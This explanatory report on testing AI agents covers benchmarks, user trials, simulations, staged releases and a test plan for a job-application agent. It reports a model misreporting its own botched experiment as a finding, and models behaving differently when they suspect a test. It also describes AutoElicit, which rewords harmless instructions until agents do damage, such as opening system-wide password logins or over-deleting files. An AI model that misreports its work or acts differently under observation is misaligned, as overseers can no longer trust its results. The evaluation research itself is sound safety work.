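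| Search for harmful behaviour | The wording of harmless instructions | Whether the agent does something unsafe | The agent and the starting state of its computer |
| Trial with users | Whether people have the agent | Time, quality or learning | Usually the list of tasks, and everyone outside the trial |
| Simulation of many agents | The agents' number, mix and instructions | Results for each user and for the group | The rules, the shared capacity and what users want |
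| Staged release with a comparison group | Who gets the agent, and when | The benefit in ordinary use | Very little; the comparison group shows what would have changed anyway |

Benchmarks alone do not close the "evaluation gap" that Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues wanted to address, as the MIT AI Risk Repository notes. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) likewise called for data on agents' effects in the world as well as on their abilities. Benchmarks have become much more realistic since then, but even a realistic one tests only the agent.

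### What benchmark scores leave out

Some benchmarks now test agents on the kind of work clients pay for. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether an agent's work on a freelance project, such as a building design or a video, is at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%. At that rate, a client would have to examine about six finished projects to find one worth accepting, and the index doesn't measure the time the client would spend doing so.

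Brand and Burnham reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on the benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that an agent could do a whole job.

Deployers can get closer to real use by testing an agent on their own staff's tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed this in early 2026. In October, the research group tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

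A score of 65% doesn't mean that an agent saves 65% of the work, because somebody still has to find and fix the faults. Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusions would have missed the mistake.

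An agent's average score can also be much higher than the share of its work that is ready to use. If a report has to meet 20 criteria and an agent meets each one 85% of the time, with independent failures, only about 4% of its reports will meet all 20 (0.85²⁰). Real failures tend to cluster, which would raise that figure, but the gap can still be wide. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model in a set of long office projects, but met every criterion in only 3% of them.

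In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch repeated its test in November with newer models, and that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Anyone choosing between them by the index alone would have missed a large difference in how much repair their work needed.

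The index combines different skills into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. The choice of tasks also matters for tests of real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Epoch used so few tasks in October that one unusually good or bad result can also move an average by several points, so the 17-point gap is a rough guide even to other work at Epoch.

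Testing an agent on a deployer's own narrow tasks can still predict whether it will be useful in practice. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Searching for harm under harmless instructions

A benchmark usually tests only one of the thousands of ways users will word a task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoElicit, a system that searches variations in wording for ones that lead an agent to do damage. It covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it excludes malicious requests and instructions hidden by attackers.

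AutoElicit starts with an ordinary task and has a language model propose a harm that could plausibly occur during it. The model then rewrites the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models reject any rewrite that is unrealistic or instructs the agent to cause the harm. The agent carries out the instruction on a test computer, and another model checks its actions for harm. If there was none, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

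In one task, an agent had to create a computer account with restricted access. After a small change to the task's wording, the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack. Vague requests to clean up files also led agents to delete too much.

The researchers spent a few hundred dollars creating 361 starting points, or seeds, from 66 ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of seeds that eventually led to harm, according to the automatic judge. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Operator, the table includes only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with the original wording.

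| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (smaller sample) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These figures measure how often a persistent search succeeds, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would run into harm. The automatic judge also overreported harm. When the researchers tested Opus 4.5 on seeds that had produced the most severe harms in Haiku, the judge reported harm for up to 93% of the operating-system seeds, but people confirmed no more than 60%.

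Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. These results give a company a list of weak points to check. With little effort, it can start by testing its own agent on instructions that caused harm with other agents.

Most of what AutoElicit finds is malfunction, because the agent departs from what its user wanted. The search would not flag an email agent that sends 130 courteous replies a day, since no single reply is unsafe. A developer could adapt the method to goal displacement by searching for wordings that make an agent pursue a number at the expense of its purpose. For the housing association's repairs agent, the judge would look for requests that were closed while the boiler was still broken.

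### Adding people and other agents

A trial with users includes the time people spend instructing the agent, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. It can therefore show that checking takes more time than the agent saves, as it did for METR's first group of developers.

*ChatBench* (2025) shows one way to connect such trials to benchmarks. It turned questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, into conversations in which people tried to find the answer with the help of models such as GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore compare a model's score with the score of people using it on the same questions. But the participants answered 13 questions in a row that somebody else had chosen, and they had to consult the model on each one. People with a question of their own might phrase it differently, stop sooner or, like many of the students in the tutor trials, never open the tool.

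A deployer can make a trial more like ordinary use by leaving some of these choices to participants. They could decide when to use the agent and how many tasks to take on, though the developers in METR's study held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI. The trial could also measure how long colleagues spend on the work they receive. A follow-on task in which people change the agent's output can detect some recomplication.

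Simulations test agents together, which matters because their combined effect can be serious. According to Willis and colleagues, AI crawlers competing for training data have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. A test of one crawler would have missed this.

With Willis and colleagues' method, a developer can read an agent's strategy before release and reject it if it is dangerous. The developer can also mix selfish and group-minded agents in every proportion to see how quickly results worsen as the selfish share grows. The most robust model differed from game to game, so passing one simulation is weak evidence of how a model will handle another kind of shared resource. The researchers regard their results as indications of risk, not forecasts.

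In a staged release, a company gives the agent to some offices or regions and withholds it from similar ones for a time. The agent then deals with real customers and colleagues, and with demands that nobody thought to simulate. Comparing the two groups works only if they have little contact with each other, which was not the case in the Copilot email trial.

### Matching tests to mechanisms

In the next table, "yes" means a test can include everything the mechanism depends on, "partly" means it can include some of that, and "hardly" means it can include almost none. The ratings are a judgement based on how each mechanism works, because no study has compared all five tests on the same agent.

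| Mechanism | Benchmark | Search for harm | User trial | Simulation | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Yes, by the agent | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| Substitution | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, for moved burdens | Partly | Yes, for moved burdens |
| Recomplication | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| Congestion | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Yes, at high adoption |
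| Rebound | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |
| Regeneration | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Hardly |

A benchmark can reveal **goal displacement** by an agent if it pushes the agent to score well on a measure, then uses hidden criteria to check whether the agent served the purpose. Models may behave differently when they identify a task as a likely test, which makes the results harder to extrapolate. Managers can also displace goals, but they are unlikely to do so until a real target affects their pay or reputation. Amazon's staff had no reason to run agents needlessly until a ranking gave them one.

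**Substitution** is easy to detect when the burden moves to someone the researchers included in the test, such as the building firm's safety office. A simulated market can also show a cost moving to other customers, but only through actions its designers allow. A lost function can go undetected in all five tests unless someone thinks to measure it.

**Recomplication** builds up as changes accumulate, so testing a follow-on task on one of the hotel group's 300 automations would miss most of it. Developers could have an agent make several hundred changes to a copy of a system in a few days, then ask people to alter that copy. This would test the effect of size, but not the effect of staff gradually forgetting over a year how the system works, so the rating is only "partly".

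**Congestion** depends on the number of users, the capacity they share and how similarly their agents choose. A simulation can include all three, but its results are sensitive to which model is used and how its instructions are worded, and real users may have alternatives that the simulation leaves out. A staged release gives better evidence if almost everyone in one place has the agent, because a release to 5% of users would miss the problem.

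**Rebound** depends on demand. A benchmark has none, and a simulation has only what its designers assumed. A user trial needs an open task list to include it, and even then may end too early. Suppose the imaginary office worker's replies eventually rise from 40 to 130 a day, and that half of the remaining increase arrives every three months:

| Length of trial | Replies a day at the end | Minutes saved | Offset |
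|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59 | 123 | 23% |
| 3 months | 85 | 70 | 56% |
| 12 months | 124 | −9 | 105% |

A one-month trial would show a useful saving, but the number of replies would still be rising, which is a warning sign. A trial should therefore record the number of replies every week and continue until it levels off.

**Regeneration** is the hardest to anticipate because it depends on how other people respond, and they seldom react while few agents are in use. A city that receives ten extra parking appeals has no reason to change its rules, so a staged release reveals little. Simulations with artificial opponents may show that a benefit is fragile, but they can test only the responses that designers have listed and would miss one that nobody thought of, such as holding every appeal in person.

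### A test plan for a job-application agent

An imaginary public employment service wants to offer job seekers an agent that finds vacancies, writes applications and submits them.

**Purpose and expected benefit.** The service wants more of its job seekers to accept an offer within 12 weeks. Without the agent, 30% do. The service records the number of applications sent but does not count it as success. To estimate the benefit, it runs a randomised trial with 700 job seekers scattered across the country, so that they rarely compete with one another. The share rises to 40% among those with the agent, so the expected benefit is 10 percentage points.

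The main concern is congestion, because the agent does not create vacancies. The second is substitution. Employers may no longer learn anything from a tailored letter, as happened on Freelancer.com, and applicants may be less prepared for interviews if they don't write their own applications. Easier applications could also lead people to send more of them (rebound), and employers might respond by adding tests (regeneration). Goal displacement could follow if the service rewarded its offices for the number of applications sent. Recomplication is less likely, because one application rarely depends on another.

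**Tests before release.** The service starts with the cheap ones:

1. It gives the agent fictional CVs and real advertisements. Recruiters who don't know who wrote each application judge whether the applicant suits the job, and staff check every factual statement.
2. It varies harmless instructions such as "make me look as strong as possible" and looks for invented qualifications, or for applications sent to the person's current employer.
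3. In the trial with 700 job seekers, it times the checking as well as the writing. It also gives both groups a practice interview without notes, to find out whether people who used the agent know less about the job.
4. It simulates a town where between 1% and 100% of applicants have the agent, with agents from several companies, and lets the employers ignore letters or limit applications.
5. It runs a staged release in 60 offices in separate towns, each with 200 job seekers. Fifteen offices get no agent. Groups of 15 others offer it to a random 10%, 50% or 90% of their job seekers, with the larger shares starting later.

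The staged release might produce these results:

| Share with the agent | Offers among users | Offers among non-users | Offers in the whole office | Expected in the whole office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 40% | 29% | 30.1% | 31% |
| 50% | 35% | 26% | 30.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 32% | 22% | 31% | 39% |

The agent mostly moves offers from one job seeker to another, since offices as a whole gain at most 1 point. At 90% adoption, the expected gain was 9 points, and 89% of it was offset. Comparing users with non-users in the same office would hide this, because users do better by 11, 9 and 10 points.

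The service also has to allow for chance. If 0.5% of the variation in results comes from differences between offices, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so the true effect at 90% adoption could be anything from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 4.5. The service could rule out the expected gain of 9 points, but it couldn't tell whether the agent helps at all.

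The service writes down its stopping rule before it sees any results. It does not begin the staged release if staff find a single invented qualification in 3,000 test applications. If they find none, the service can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the test applications resemble real ones. It halts the release if offers in a group of offices fall 5 points below those in the comparison offices. It goes ahead with general release only if the best estimate of the gain at 90% adoption is at least half the expected gain. Given the results in the table, it would not release the agent in this form, but it might limit each person to ten applications a week and test that version.

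If a later version passes, the service keeps a few comparison offices without the agent for another year after release. It tracks applications per vacancy, interviews per application and job offers to people who don't use the agent. Every few months it also asks employers whether they have added tests or stopped reading letters, since they may do so only once the agent is common. The service repeats the cheaper tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because agents running the new model can crowd together in conditions where the old ones did not.

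### Whether the testing is worth the delay

A plan like this takes at least a year, and if the agent works, the delay harms job seekers. Suppose the service has 10,000 new job seekers every three months, and the agent would help an additional 10% of them get an offer within 12 weeks. Every three months of delay would then leave 1,000 people without an offer they could have had.

The case for testing depends on how long a bad agent would otherwise stay in use. Let p be the chance that the agent does net harm, D the months of delay and M the months before anyone would notice the harm without a test. If a bad agent does as much harm each month as a good one does good, a reliable test prevents more harm than the delay causes when

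p > D ÷ (D + M)

If testing would delay release by six months and a harm would go unnoticed for two years, testing is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 20%. If users would notice the harm within two months, the chance would have to be above 75%. The formula leaves out the cost of the test. By this formula, long tests make sense for slow, hidden losses such as rebound and recomplication, and a quick release makes sense for an agent whose failures are obvious and easy to reverse.

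The objection is also weaker against some tests than others. AutoElicit's seeds cost a few hundred dollars, and simulations can run while developers are still working on the product. A staged release delays the benefit only for people who have to wait, and many companies can't supply everyone at once anyway. In that case, choosing at random who goes first adds little delay, though the company still has to collect the data.

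A company can't test for some losses on its own. A supplier with 5% of the market can't stage a release in which 90% of applicants have an agent, because most of those agents would belong to its competitors. A supplier that holds back its release may also lose customers to one that doesn't. A public employment service or a large job site is better placed to run the test, since it can observe applicants whichever agent they use.

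Agents also change quickly. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down was out of date within about a year, and a service that spends a year testing one version may have results for a product that nobody sells any more. The service can reduce this problem by upgrading the model during the staged release and recording the date of each change. Measuring results against the comparison offices would still show whether having the agent helped overall, but the service would know less about which version was responsible.
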